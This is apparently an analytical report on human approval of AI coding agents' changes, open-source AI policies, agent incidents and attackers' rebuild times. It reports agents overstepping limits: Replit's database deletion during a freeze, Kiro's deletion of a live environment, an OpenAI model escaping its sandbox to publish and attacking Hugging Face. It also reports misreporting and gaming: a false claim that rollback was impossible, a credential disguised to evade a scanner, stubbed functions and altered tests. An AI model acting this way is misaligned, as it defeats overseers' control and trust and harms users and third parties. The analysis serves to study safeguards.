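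The posts also suggest that ownership and careful review reinforce each other. According to one, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". According to another, review improves when a team refuses to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse, because authors then know they own the output. If both are right, naming an owner could improve review, but only if the owner reads the code.

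None of this shows how many practitioners hold each view. The 3,100 documents are a random sample of posts, and people who post differ from other practitioners. For example, a developer who finds agents' pull requests unremarkable has little reason to start a Reddit thread about them. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that early adopters and vendors are over-represented, that some people wrote with hindsight after an incident, and that AI may have written some of the documents. Their paired searches were a good way to find arguments on each side, but they make counts of those arguments meaningless.

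The researchers turned to theory partly because their own GitHub data was hard to interpret. Among merged requests from agents, the share with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to near the rate for people's requests (about 14 per cent) by early 2026. This is more encouraging than the older AIDev data, in which 61 per cent of agents' requests had no recorded review. However, for 40.1 per cent of agents' requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for people's requests was 21.5 per cent. Agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

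### What open-source projects demand

Some open-source projects now have rules for contributors who use AI. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, examined 1,000 popular GitHub repositories and found AI policies in 118 of them. Of these policies, 78 per cent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51 per cent required contributors to disclose them, and 74 per cent (88 policies) required a human in the loop. Those 88 policies cover less than 9 per cent of the repositories examined.

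The human in the loop is usually the contributor. The Selenium project, which develops a tool for testing websites, tells contributors to read, review and understand AI output before they ask anyone else to review it. This gives the change one informed reader, but that reader is also proposing it. Separation of duties still depends on a maintainer, one of the people who run the project and decide what to merge.

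A larger study, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, followed within months. It covered 2,000 repositories and 36 well-known projects and organisations, which yielded 281 policies in total. Of these, 83.3 per cent permitted or encouraged AI-written code and 14.9 per cent forbade it. About two-thirds (67.3 per cent) required a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing or being able to explain the code. The earlier study's figure was 74 per cent, but the two studies used different samples and definitions, so the fall doesn't show that projects relaxed their rules.

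Only 43.4 per cent of the policies make the contributor accountable for the change, though none releases contributors from accountability. Hora and colleagues write that autonomous agents remain "largely forbidden", but they count only 26 explicit bans, about 9 per cent of the policies. Many of the other policies effectively exclude unattended agents because they require a person who understands the code.

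These written rules may not be followed in practice, and a maintainer can't see whether a contributor understood what she submitted. Hora and colleagues cite a finding by Elazhary and colleagues that most projects depart from their own written contribution process. The rules are also new. Of 92 separate AI policy files, 84 date from 2026, and about half have changed since they were created.

Projects' written policies are harsher than the reviewers in the survey. The most common measure against poor AI submissions was to close them with little or no review, which appeared 91 times. Rahman and colleagues suggest that projects with many submissions may make closure a formal rule while individual reviewers prefer to give people a chance, or that respondents may have wanted to appear fair. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) lists protecting maintainers' scarce attention among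 the aims of AI policies, but *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) reports that none of the policies of six major open-source organisations protects maintainers' workload.

### The owner in name only

A project or company can name a person responsible for every change and still have nobody who could have stopped a bad one. The responsible person needs the authority to refuse a change, and enough time and knowledge to judge when to refuse.

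If one developer owned all 40 of the shop's daily changes, she would have only 12 minutes for each. In *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, Camargo (2026) imagines a model writing an instruction that divides by zero, a developer approving it without paying close attention, and a student being unable to enrol as a result. Camargo points out that approval doesn't change who wrote the instruction, and that responsibility for the failure is a separate question. If the developer's employer gave her only 12 minutes, the employer surely bears some of that responsibility.

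An owner can also accept responsibility for code without being able to repair it. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of students who built software with agents, 17 students (52 per cent) felt responsible for defects in the code, but six of them could not modify it without the agent. Professionals should do better than students working to a deadline.

Lack of authority is harder to spot. A manager may insist on a release, or the tools may act after the owner has stopped watching. Farrag and Saber describe how a GitHub pull request set to merge automatically can merge after its approver has moved on. The automatic merge stays on even if someone with write access, including an agent working on the same branch, adds further changes. Optional settings prevent this, but the approver may not be the one who chooses them. Farrag and Saber and *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) both connect coding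 agents to Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system she had little control over.

Supporters of named ownership can answer that accountability need not mean blame. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), a study of the rules of 67 open-source projects, describes accountability as a duty to explain a change, revise it and keep maintaining it. A reviewer can test this before the merge by asking the owner about the code. The owner could have an agent write her reply, but that would break 78 of the policies Hora and colleagues examined, which forbid AI-written comments and discussion. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the duty makes it harder for people to take part. The test also works only if someone asks a useful question. The login edit's owner could have explained both lines without mentioning that anyone can forge the label.

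Another answer is that the person responsible for code doesn't have to read all of it. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) examines the writing of four well-known practitioners, all of whom keep responsibility for the outcome with a person. One of them no longer reads much code but still thinks hard about architecture and dependencies. Taking responsibility this way is plausible for someone who designed the system and can reverse any part of it, but much less so for an employee who inherits an agent's code along with her other work.

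Even a weak owner is better than none in a case like the delivery dates, where the shop mainly needed someone who had agreed to deal with problems. She could learn the code when the courier changed its schedule. She would help much less with the login edit, because the thieves would already have broken into the accounts by the time anyone called her.

An organisation can easily check whether its owners review changes or just approve them by counting how often they refuse one. Suppose 5 per cent of the changes that reach an owner contain a security flaw. If she reviews carefully and catches 40 per cent of them, she should refuse about 2 per cent of all changes on security grounds alone. She would then have a 0.98³⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.2 per cent, of approving 300 in a row. If she rushes and catches only 10 per cent of the flaws, that chance rises to 22 per cent.

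A long run of approvals should prompt a conversation with the owner. The changes may be better than the organisation assumed, she may lack the time or knowledge to examine them, or she may have learned that managers overrule her. If managers do overrule her, the record should name the manager as the owner of any change released over her objection.

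## Incidents in which agents changed production systems

The owner of a system can refuse a change only if she sees it before it takes effect. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, instructed a coding agent to show him every proposed change before making it, but the agent deleted his live database without asking.

### Replit's deleted database

Lemkin was building software over 12 days with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code for users. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. SFist (2025) reports that the agent later acknowledged disregarding a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Both rules seem to have been instructions in a conversation, with no technical block to enforce them. The agent was working in the development environment, where people build and test software, but could also reach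 the production database, which held the real data.

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, could not restore the data. He found that it could, according to posts that LatestLY reproduces. Documentation quoted in The Stack also describes the rollback as covering "any database changes". If Lemkin had trusted the agent, he might have given up on data he could have recovered. Organisations should keep recovery instructions where access doesn't depend on the agent, and practise them without its help.

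Some press coverage dwelt on the agent's explanation, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour even when that account is false.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, treated the deletion as the company's failure. He called it "unacceptable", offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem, NDTV reports. According to Fortune (2025), he also announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes without risking live code.

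A compulsory approval step would probably have stopped the deletion, since Lemkin had frozen the system and had good reason to refuse. But he would have had to recognise one command as destructive after days of approving others. Separate databases would have protected the data even if he had missed it.

### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, let the company's Kiro agent change a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Standard. The report relied on four unnamed people. One of them said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", as quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed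 on AI tools*.

The newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, although they normally would.

Amazon disputes this account in the post *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. It attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. Amazon says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson added that Kiro by default requests authorisation before taking any action, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

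Kiro requests approval by default, but that doesn't show whether anyone approved the deletion. The engineer could have switched the requests off or approved one without thinking. Even a careful approval would have come from the person who gave Kiro the task, so it would not have provided separation of duties.

Amazon also told the newspaper that AI tools were involved by coincidence, because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo replies that a person could have made the error, but an agent did. Both points have some merit. The excessive permissions were the easier problem to fix, but they did no harm until something used them. An agent that chooses deletion as a repair may use them sooner than an engineer would.

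Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about a second outage, which the newspaper linked to another Amazon coding tool. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It had earlier told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if something went wrong internally, but outsiders can't check because AWS did not publish its internal report.

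Amazon blamed permissions, but it says the numerous safeguards it has since added include mandatory peer review for production access. This could mean that a colleague approves each production change, or approves who and what may make such changes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* presents peer review as a safeguard that was missing when the agents acted.

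A second engineer would probably have questioned a request to delete a live environment. Narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion even if nobody was paying attention, but permissions were the control that failed. Amazon blamed "user error", but the user was its own engineer, using its own tool with permissions that the company controlled.

### A model that posted to public GitHub

An agent can also get past an access limit that worked as intended on earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. While OpenAI was evaluating it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, the model found a better method. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it instead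 followed the contest's rules, which tell entrants to submit a pull request on GitHub.

The model was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then opened a pull request on the contest's public repository. Earlier models had stopped at the same obstacle.

GitHub's usual approval step could not prevent the harm in OpenAI's case, because opening the pull request was enough to publish the method. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six successive record submissions cite it. One of those came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest. In AISI's July incident, by contrast, the malicious code could do damage only if a maintainer merged it, and the maintainer refused.

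The damage was small because the model published only a technique for training small models. If the model had published customers' records in the same way, closing the pull request would not have made them private again.

In a second example, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a scanner blocked its use of a credential, the model disguised the credential and said it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI argues that each step in a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the result. A developer who approves actions one at a time can miss the problem for the same reason.

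OpenAI paused access to the model and described the episode as a failure of its own tests and safeguards. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that tracks the whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the rest to be low-severity but gave no figures. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end, and only a timeout prevented the command from running.

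Requiring human approval would have helped only if the model could not bypass it, and this model had just bypassed the sandbox. A barrier outside the environment the agent can affect, for example on the network that carries its traffic, would be stronger. Keeping GitHub credentials out of reach would have added another barrier, since GitHub accepts pull requests only from signed-in accounts. The easiest precaution would have been to remove the contest's conflicting instruction. OpenAI did benefit from a form of staged release, because it found the problem while only a limited group of its own staff had access.

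### The port of Bun

Agents changed far more code in the port of Bun, with much better results. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and its command-line tool gets over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he was reporting on his employer's product.

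In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes supervising AI agents that ported Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days. The Zig code had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. The port used about 50 workflows, with around 64 agents running at the peak, and the final change added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read it, roughly a working year.

Several checks took the place of reading every line. Before the agents started, Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. During the port, at least two agents reviewed each piece of work. They saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled but would have freed memory a library was still using.

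Bun's existing tests were the strongest check. They are written in TypeScript, so the same suite could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux it made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port only after the suite passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were running. He also compared many passages of old and new code himself, and checked that the reviewing agents were finding real discrepancies.

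When he saw a recurring fault, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, some agents made the code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, until he told the reviewers to reject long comments that excused workarounds. Instructions were not enough for some tests, which used so much memory and disk space that they needed "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system enforce limits. Lemkin's code freeze had been only an instruction, without that kind of enforcement.

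The port had human sign-off, because Sumner merged it himself. But he had also directed the agents, and he does not mention anyone else approving the merge. He kept the merge separate from the release, saying he was confident enough to commit to the new version but not yet to ship it.

Claude Code began using the new version on 17 June, and Willison found the unreleased version number in his own copy. The stable release followed on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge (*Bun 1.4*, 2026). The work therefore took 11 days to reach a merge and 109 days to reach a stable release.

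### What broke in Bun afterwards

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions (things that worked in the old version but not in the new one), and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the feature worked for developers testing Bun but broke for users. Someone comparing the two versions line by line could easily have missed the error.

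In another case, the agents left a number in the code with a comment marking it as a placeholder. This number cut how many long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. A human reader would have had a better chance of catching this error.

More faults appeared after the stable release. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), Sumner's release notes from 4 September, reports 202 fixed issues and labels at least 12 faults as regressions in version 1.4.0. *Bun v1.4.3* (2026), dated 10 October, reports another 166. These totals are weak evidence about the port itself, because version 1.4 also added many features and fixed more than 2,900 older issues.

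One of the September fixes closed a security hole like the one in the login edit. When a program connected to another server, Bun could check that server's certificate against a name in a request header, which many applications copy from user input. The notes do not identify the port as the cause. If the hole predated the port, a faithful translation would have preserved it and the tests would still have passed.

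Sumner reports that the code went through 11 rounds of AI security review after the merge. Changelog's *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) counts 36 reachable security issues patched in the week of the merge, some of which may have been older than the port. Finding them after the merge did less harm than it might have because the new code had not yet reached a stable release.

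According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, critics say that some tests were altered so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that no tests were skipped or deleted. Both claims could be true, since an altered test still runs. A team that relies on tests instead of reading the code should have a person approve every change to an existing test, which is much less work.

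In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, written before the stable release, Piirainen objects to repeated delays and to the pace of automated work that followed the port. He counts over 5,000 open pull requests, and about 15,800 commits from Bun's bot in a month, compared with 790 from Sumner. The delays could mean that the staged release was working as intended, or that the merge came too early. The commit counts don't measure the quality of the work, but they suggest that people can examine only a small share of it.

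The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release, according to Sumner's list. In one test, memory use after 2,000 builds fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Prisma, a company that runs customers' applications on Bun, tested the port against failures it had encountered with the old version and reports that the port "handled them perfectly".

Few projects could copy this approach safely. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely says it requires a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily on AI. (Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices.) A translation is also easier to check because the old version defines the correct behavior. The online shop had no such reference for its login edit, because the ticket asked for a change in how the login check behaved.

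### Sign-off compared with other controls

The table gives a judgement of how each control would have worked, or did work, in the four cases.

| Case | Human sign-off | Narrower access | Backup or rollback | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Probably enough, if the tool enforced it | Would have prevented the deletion | Restored the data | Little use against a direct command to the database |
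| Kiro | A second engineer would probably have objected | Would have prevented it, if set correctly | Might have shortened the outage | A trial on a copy might have exposed the problem |
| OpenAI's GitHub posting | Unreliable, because the model could get around limits | The sandbox failed; a separate network block might have held | No use once others had read the method | Limited internal use exposed the problem early |
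| Bun | Line-by-line reading would have caught some regressions | Kept agents from disrupting one another's work | The old version remained available | Exposed regressions before the stable release |

For destructive actions, limits on an agent's access seem to work better than human approval, mainly because they don't depend on anyone paying attention. But a misconfigured limit can fail completely, as happened at Amazon, while approval fails occasionally in every system.

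Suppose a company runs one agent on each of 20 systems. Each agent takes 200 actions a day, and one action in 2,000 would destroy something important. If people must approve every action and stop 90 per cent of the destructive ones, one gets through every five days on average. If the company relies on access limits instead, and has set them correctly on 19 of the 20 systems, one gets through every ten days, always on the misconfigured system. With both controls, one gets through every 100 days, if people are as alert on that system as elsewhere.

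These rates are invented, but many companies would see a similar difference in workload. Approving every action means making 4,000 decisions a day, while checking the access limits means examining 20 sets of permissions and rechecking whenever one changes. A second person's time is probably better spent on the permissions, and Amazon's new peer review may work this way.

Backups and staged releases can limit the damage when earlier controls fail to stop a mistake. A backup helps only if the agent can't delete it, and restoring it doesn't make published information private again. A staged release limits how many people a bad change reaches, but only if somebody notices the fault before the next stage.

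None of these alternatives would have helped much with the login edit, since the agent needed access to the file, no data had been lost, and the change appeared successful once live. An organisation could therefore let agents delete test data without approval, where access limits and backups protect that data well, and still require a person to review changes to the login code.

### Why incidents don't give a rate

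These cases can't show how often agents cause harm. The number of incidents that become public is

agent changes × share that cause harm × share of harmful changes that become public.

Outsiders know none of these three quantities. Suppose a search finds four incidents. If agents made 10 million changes and 1 per cent of the harmful ones became public, then one change in 25,000 did harm. If agents made a billion changes and half of the harmful ones became public, the figure is one in 125 million. The same four incidents are consistent with rates that differ by a factor of 5,000.

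The incidents also became public in different ways. Lemkin posted about his database on social media, unnamed insiders told a newspaper about Kiro, and OpenAI chose to disclose its own incident. Vanlightly writes that he "stumbled on" another case days after the Replit deletion, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a man who was trying it out. Successes are even less likely to be recorded. Bun's port attracted attention because of its size, but routine work, such as correctly fixing a date format, goes unreported.

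The published cases are also more likely to involve damage that people notice at once, such as a missing database or a stopped service, than hidden flaws like the login edit. Records of even well-known incidents can be wrong. The AI-generated text in OECD's incident database entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered his data. The survey counts have a different problem, because each sponsor defines an incident in its own way.

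Incident reports alone also cannot show that missing approval made harm more likely, because that depends on how many of all agents' changes lacked approval. Suppose three of four incidents involved changes that no second person had approved. Unapproved changes would be 27 times as likely as approved ones to end in a reported incident if 10 per cent of all agents' changes lacked that approval, but equally likely if 75 per cent did.

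A company can calculate these rates for its own systems if it logs every change an agent makes, whether a person approved it, and whether it later caused an incident. Deciding by risk which changes need approval would distort the comparison, as it does with Meta's RADAR. The company could instead choose at random which low-risk changes need approval, then compare incident rates for the approved and unapproved changes after a year.

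## How quickly attackers rebuild their infrastructure

Thieves can use the hole in the online shop's login check only if they have computers from which to guess passwords. Guesses from a single machine would stand out, so criminals often use a botnet, a group of infected computers or household devices that they control remotely. Defenders can attack the botnet even before anyone finds the hole. The time this gains the shop depends on how quickly the thieves replace the machines they lose.

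### What defenders take away

Infected machines get instructions from a command-and-control server, which they usually find through a domain name. The attacker also needs accounts with hosting companies and other online services. A takedown is the removal or seizure of any of these. A hosting company can switch off the server, a court can order a registrar to hand over the domain, and a service provider can close the attacker's accounts. Network operators can also discard all traffic to and from a server, which leaves it running but cuts it off.

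Rebuilding used to take skilled work. Someone had to rent a new server, install and configure the software, direct the infected machines to it and fix whatever broke. *KV-botnet*, a report by the network operator Lumen, describes a botnet that served Chinese state-sponsored groups. After Lumen exposed it in December 2023, one part was inactive for about fifteen days, and Lumen thinks the operators were busy restoring a more important part. APNIC's *Botnets never die* (2025) reports that another botnet, Aisuru, stopped in September 2024 after researchers exposed it and returned in a new version in October. Both pauses followed publicity, so they are only a rough guide to rebuild time, which is the time between losing infrastructure in a takedown and having a working replacement.

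Defenders also share blocklists of addresses, domains and files known to be malicious. A blocklist entry works only until the attacker replaces the listed item with a new one that has no bad reputation. Lumen (2026) tracked the servers of Rhadamanthys, a password-stealing service that criminals rent. When Lumen first wrote about these servers, more than 60 per cent of them had not been flagged by any scanner on VirusTotal, a widely used checking site. Lumen sells a product meant to fill this gap, but the gap exists because blocklists contain only what is already known to be malicious.

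Some traces are harder for attackers to replace than others. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined four server addresses with no record of malicious activity. The servers at those addresses all presented the same cryptographic key, and a search for that key found 22 servers in total. A blocklist would have missed all of them, but whoever set them up had reused one configuration.

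### The six-minute move

In July 2026, the security company Trend Micro published a case that suggests AI agents could make server takedowns much less useful. *Six Minutes to Compromise* analyses about 200 session logs from 19 March to 21 April, left by a Russian-speaking criminal who worked alone. He used Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to run a botnet of eight computers at a dental clinic, which also gave him access to the clinic's database. When firewalls and antivirus software began to block his connections, he had the agent move the operation to a new server with a different design.

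| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:42 | The criminal told the agent to begin |
| 12:48 | The new server was running |
| 14:20 | He returned from a break and learned that no infected computers had connected |
| 15:12 | The agent worked out that traffic was still going to both the old and new servers |
| 15:22 | He shut down the old server, and the agent confirmed that every infected computer was back |

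The six minutes in the title cover only the first step. The criminal regained control of all the computers after 2 hours 40 minutes, including his break. Trend Micro says the later debugging took ten minutes, but that matches only the final step in its timeline. The last reconnection came 62 minutes after he returned. Adding the first six minutes brings the move to 68 minutes, even excluding the whole interval between the first step and his return.

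The attacker had also planned the move. He had the agent write a guide to the old system beforehand, and that system was still running. Trend Micro infers that he could recover from a takedown in a few minutes by repeating the process on another server, though he never had to.

A real takedown might have been easier for the attacker in one respect, because the fault that kept the infected computers away from the new server arose from leaving the old one on. But the mixed traffic suggests that both servers were behind the same public address, so the computers did not need a new address to connect to. If defenders had seized that address or closed the account behind it, a new server might not have brought the computers back. The inference is fairly convincing for the loss of a server but much weaker for the loss of a botnet.

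The logs show that the agent did most of the technical work. Trend Micro credits it with all the coding and command execution and 90 per cent of the diagnosis and debugging. The criminal wrote only 11 per cent of the text in the logs. Trend Micro's summary treats that figure as his share of the work, but it is a poor measure because a short instruction can decide what a long program does. He also depended on a commercial model that sometimes refused his requests. The agent declined to write malware that would spread by itself, and the logs show that he gave up on tasks when he couldn't get around a refusal.

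Trend Micro estimates that an experienced developer could have written the same code within a day. Such a developer could then also have written a script to install it on any new server. The agent probably mattered mainly because it let someone without these skills do the same, and other attackers have rebuilt quickly without an agent.

### Tycoon2FA

Tycoon2FA is a phishing service that criminals rent by subscription. It shows the victim a fake login page, passes the password and one-time code to the real site, and keeps the session cookie, a small file that proves the user has logged in. The criminal can then enter the account despite its two-step protection. Microsoft (2026) says the service's emails reached more than 500,000 organisations a month. Help Net Security's *Authorities pull plug on Tycoon 2FA phishing-as-a-service platform* quotes Europol, the EU's police agency, as saying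 the service had enabled unauthorised access to nearly 100,000 organisations.

On 4 March 2026, Europol announced that police in six countries and several companies had disrupted the phishing service Tycoon2FA. They took down 330 domains that hosted phishing pages and control panels. Cloudflare removed the service's projects that it found on its hosting platform, and Microsoft began civil legal action to seize domains.

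CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that activity fell to 25 per cent of its earlier level on 4 and 5 March, then fully recovered. CrowdStrike doesn't date the full recovery, but says it began on the day of the announcement. Between 4 and 6 March, its incident-response team responded to at least 30 suspected incidents. These figures come from attacks on CrowdStrike's customers, so they may not match Tycoon2FA's activity elsewhere.

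If activity had returned to normal on the third day, the takedown would have prevented the equivalent of 1.5 days of attacks, or 5 per cent of a month's attacks. CrowdStrike cites a figure of more than 30 million malicious emails in one month. At that rate, the takedown would have stopped about 1.5 million emails, a real benefit to the recipients but only a small setback for the service.

CrowdStrike's evidence suggests that Tycoon2FA recovered largely by using infrastructure it already had. CrowdStrike lists ten phishing domains that it first saw between 4 and 6 March. One, on Cloudflare's platform, was already inactive, which CrowdStrike takes as a sign that the takedown had worked there. The other nine were all registered before 4 March. Two of the domains were other people's sites that the attackers had compromised. CrowdStrike also suggests that the operators acquired eight new login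 addresses after the disruption, because it first saw them on or after 1 March. But it first saw only two of the ten addresses in its table after 4 March.

Tycoon2FA's operators used generative AI before and after the takedown to make harmless-looking decoy pages for visitors who failed the service's location check. CrowdStrike doesn't credit AI with the recovery. The operators had a finished kit, paying customers and spare domains, so they had relatively little to rebuild.

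### Kimwolf

Kimwolf is a botnet built mainly from Android TV boxes. Its operators used it to knock websites and game servers offline by flooding them with traffic. It grew out of another botnet, Aisuru, in the second half of 2025. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet’s swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers* reports the security firm Synthient's estimate that Kimwolf took over more than two million devices.

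Starting in October 2025, Lumen blocked more than 550 Aisuru and Kimwolf botnet servers in four months, between four and five a day. The operators typically reacted "within hours—sometimes minutes" by setting up replacements and having the infected devices download new software. They had designed the system expecting to keep losing servers.

Lumen attributes Kimwolf's recoveries to automated redeployment and to people who logged in from home internet connections. It doesn't mention AI in these recoveries, although it claims elsewhere in its report that generative AI lets attackers rebuild their infrastructure at machine speed. Skilled operators with scripts and spare capacity could therefore already replace a server about as quickly as the criminal in Trend Micro's logs, and they did it under pressure with a far larger botnet.

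The blocking still hampered the operators to some extent. Lumen's graph shows the number of infected devices repeatedly falling and growing back, and the company argues that each block took up the operators' time, money and attention. But they kept the botnet running through months of blocking.

On 19 March 2026, investigators seized domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure belonging to Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. The four botnets had infected more than three million devices. Canadian and German police acted against people who ran the botnets at the same time.

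It is unclear whether Kimwolf recovered from this. Lumen calls it "no longer active", but CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reports that the botnet is running a newer version. This version looks up its server's address on the Ethereum blockchain, where no registrar can hand the record to police, and has a backup route through the Tor anonymity network.

However, Unit 42 found the newer version on 3 February, more than six weeks before the seizure, and the 22 linked servers had also appeared by early February. Unit 42 regards the backup route as a response to takedowns in December 2025. These findings show that the developers prepared for another takedown, but not that their preparations worked in March. According to CyberScoop, it isn't clear whether the original operators made the newer version. Unit 42 attributes that version's resilience to backup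 routes and doesn't mention AI.

### Two attacks that used AI agents

AI had a clearer role in a case reported by Google. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials in under six* (2026), a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used a coding chatbot and prepared instructions to assemble a group of agents. The agents scanned for weaknesses and stole thousands of passwords and other credentials from third parties. They fixed faults and switched between network addresses without an operator.

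According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some*, the criminal planned, built and ran the campaign in under six hours. The article is inconsistent about whether this includes the original break-in. This matters for takedowns, because an attacker who loses a victim's cloud account has to break into another before starting again. Nobody removed the infrastructure during the campaign, so the case doesn't show how long rebuilding would take.

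Blocklists have another weakness. The attack traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so blocking them might have cut off an honest business as well.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had the same feature but no human attacker. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents in one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve the evaluation's tasks. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account, in which the agents took over a testing environment hosted by another company and used it as a base for the entire campaign.

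Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from between 9 and 13 July, according to an excerpt from Hugging Face's timeline that skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The agents worked through short-lived environments and placed their command-and-control on ordinary public web services, an arrangement Elastic Security Labs calls "self-migrating". Defenders would have struggled to keep an address blocklist current, and blocking a public service would have affected its other users. But the agents kept one outside base throughout, and none of these accounts describes a takedown followed by a rebuild.

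Agents inside OpenAI did something closer to a rebuild just before the attack. They had improvised a message board on an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July after finding that agents had compromised it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had found another way to leave one another messages. The comparison is imperfect because the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board and weren't trying to prevent a new one.

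| Case | What the attackers lost | Time | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dental-clinic botnet | Nothing: a planned move | 6 minutes to a running server, 2 hours 40 minutes to full control | An AI agent and a prepared guide |
| Tycoon2FA, March 2026 | 330 domains and hosted pages | Recovery began the same day; date of full return not given | A finished kit and domains it already held |
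| Kimwolf, from October 2025 | More than 550 servers over four months, with Aisuru | Hours, sometimes minutes, for a replacement | Experienced operators and automated redeployment |
| Kimwolf, March 2026 | Domains and servers, with police action against operators | No clear evidence of a return | Backup routes existed, but whether they worked is unclear |
| Google's credential-theft case | Nothing | Under 6 hours to plan, build and run | AI agents on a victim's cloud systems |
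| Hugging Face attack | No known loss during the attack | No rebuild time | AI agents using other companies' services |

On the available evidence, AI played little or no part in the two confirmed cases where criminals recovered from losses that defenders had imposed. In the cases that did depend on AI, attackers built or moved infrastructure quickly, but there had been no takedown. AI may do more to increase the number of criminals who can rebuild quickly than to speed up the most skilled. A takedown that would once have stopped an unskilled criminal for weeks might now stop him for an afternoon.

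### The share of time online

A simple formula shows how much a faster rebuild could matter. If defenders repeatedly take an attacker's infrastructure down and the attacker always rebuilds it,

share of time online = time before takedown / (time before takedown + rebuild time).

Suppose defenders need 48 hours to find and remove each new server. If the attacker needs 24 hours to rebuild, they have a server online 67 per cent of the time (48/(48 + 24)). If rebuilding takes six minutes (0.1 hours), they have one online 99.8 per cent of the time (48/48.1).

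| Rebuild time | Takedown after 48 hours | Takedown after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 67% | 50% |
| 2 hours 40 minutes | 95% | 90% |
| 6 minutes | 99.8% | 99.6% |

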